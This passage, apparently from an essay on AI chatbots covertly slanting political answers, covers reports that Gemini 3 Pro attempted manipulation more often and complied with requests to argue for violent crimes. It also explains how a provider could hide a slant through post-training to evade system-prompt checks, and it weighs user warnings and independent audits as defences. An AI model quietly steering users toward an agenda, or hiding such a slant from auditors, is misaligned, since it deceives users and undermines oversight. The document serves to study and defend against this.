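Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show how hard it is to apply such a threshold. Google reported that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, examined the published results and disagreed with that reading. On one measure, the odds that a person's view would flip were more than double those with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test had so few participants that even this increase could be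 due to chance, so it was far too small to detect the effect of a 0.1 SD slant.

In their own test, Kowal and colleagues also instructed models to argue for plainly harmful acts, such as violent crimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The results for GPT and Claude suggest that training can stop a model from helping outsiders with harmful persuasion. Such training doesn't protect users from the provider, which controls it. A request to mention journey times first also wouldn't appear harmful.

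OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, includes a promise that fits the rail case more closely. The model may not steer users toward an agenda of its own, and both selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints count as steering. If OpenAI broke this rule on the rail line, critics could cite it against the company. They would still need evidence of the breach, and OpenAI could change the rule at any time.

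Outsiders can check published system prompts for slant, if the published text is complete. A provider that put the slant in its prompt would risk someone finding a line about railways. It could avoid that by building the slant in during post-training, since the prompt would then show no sign of it. Publication still helps because it makes quick, last-minute slanting riskier.

### What users can do for themselves

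Users could try to become more resistant to persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a September 2026 paper not yet peer-reviewed, tested a general warning of a few sentences about how language models can emphasise one side of an issue. In the study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

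Across the two experiments, the warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue gave no clear extra protection. This is encouraging because users of a slanted chatbot would not know its direction. People's general trust in AI did not fall detectably, but the experiments did not test whether the warning makes people reject accurate corrections.

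If a warning also halved the effect of quiet steering, it would cut the 505 votes in the earlier rail example to about 260. That estimate is optimistic, because the participants read the warning just before a chatbot argued with them, whereas warnings failed in the study of slanted writing assistants. A notice people have seen every day for a year may also have less effect than one they read a minute ago. And the provider that slants the answers would be responsible for displaying the warning.

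Using several chatbots weakens a slant more predictably. If the resident asks another company's chatbot half her questions about the railway, and that chatbot has no slant on the subject, the average slant in what she reads falls from 0.1 to 0.05 SD. But she couldn't tell by comparing the two chatbots that one had been tampered with, because models from different companies already differ by much more than 0.1 SD. A second chatbot also wouldn't help if both models had learned the same slant from similar training text, or if one government had put pressure on both companies.

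### Audits of real accounts

Independent audits of real accounts, like the Princeton ones around the 2026 midterms, have the best chance of revealing a chatbot's slant without the provider's help, because the provider could give auditors special answers only if it recognised them among its ordinary users.

An audit of this kind would have to begin long before the vote. Detecting a shift of 0.1 SD takes about 470 matched pairs of answers, which 160 volunteers could provide by each asking three questions before the change and repeating them afterwards. Running a volunteer panel all year would cost more than a single study, and someone would have to choose the subjects in advance. A national panel would probably cover taxes and immigration but not a city's railway, so a local newspaper or university would have to add questions about it.

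The auditors would also need permission to publish their findings and to continue testing afterwards. A company's terms of service may restrict automated questions, and a provider could close the volunteers' accounts. The DSA's right of access would help researchers in Europe, but it covers data that the company holds or displays, not experiments on the chatbot. If the provider had introduced the slant before the volunteers saved their first answers, the audit would find no change.
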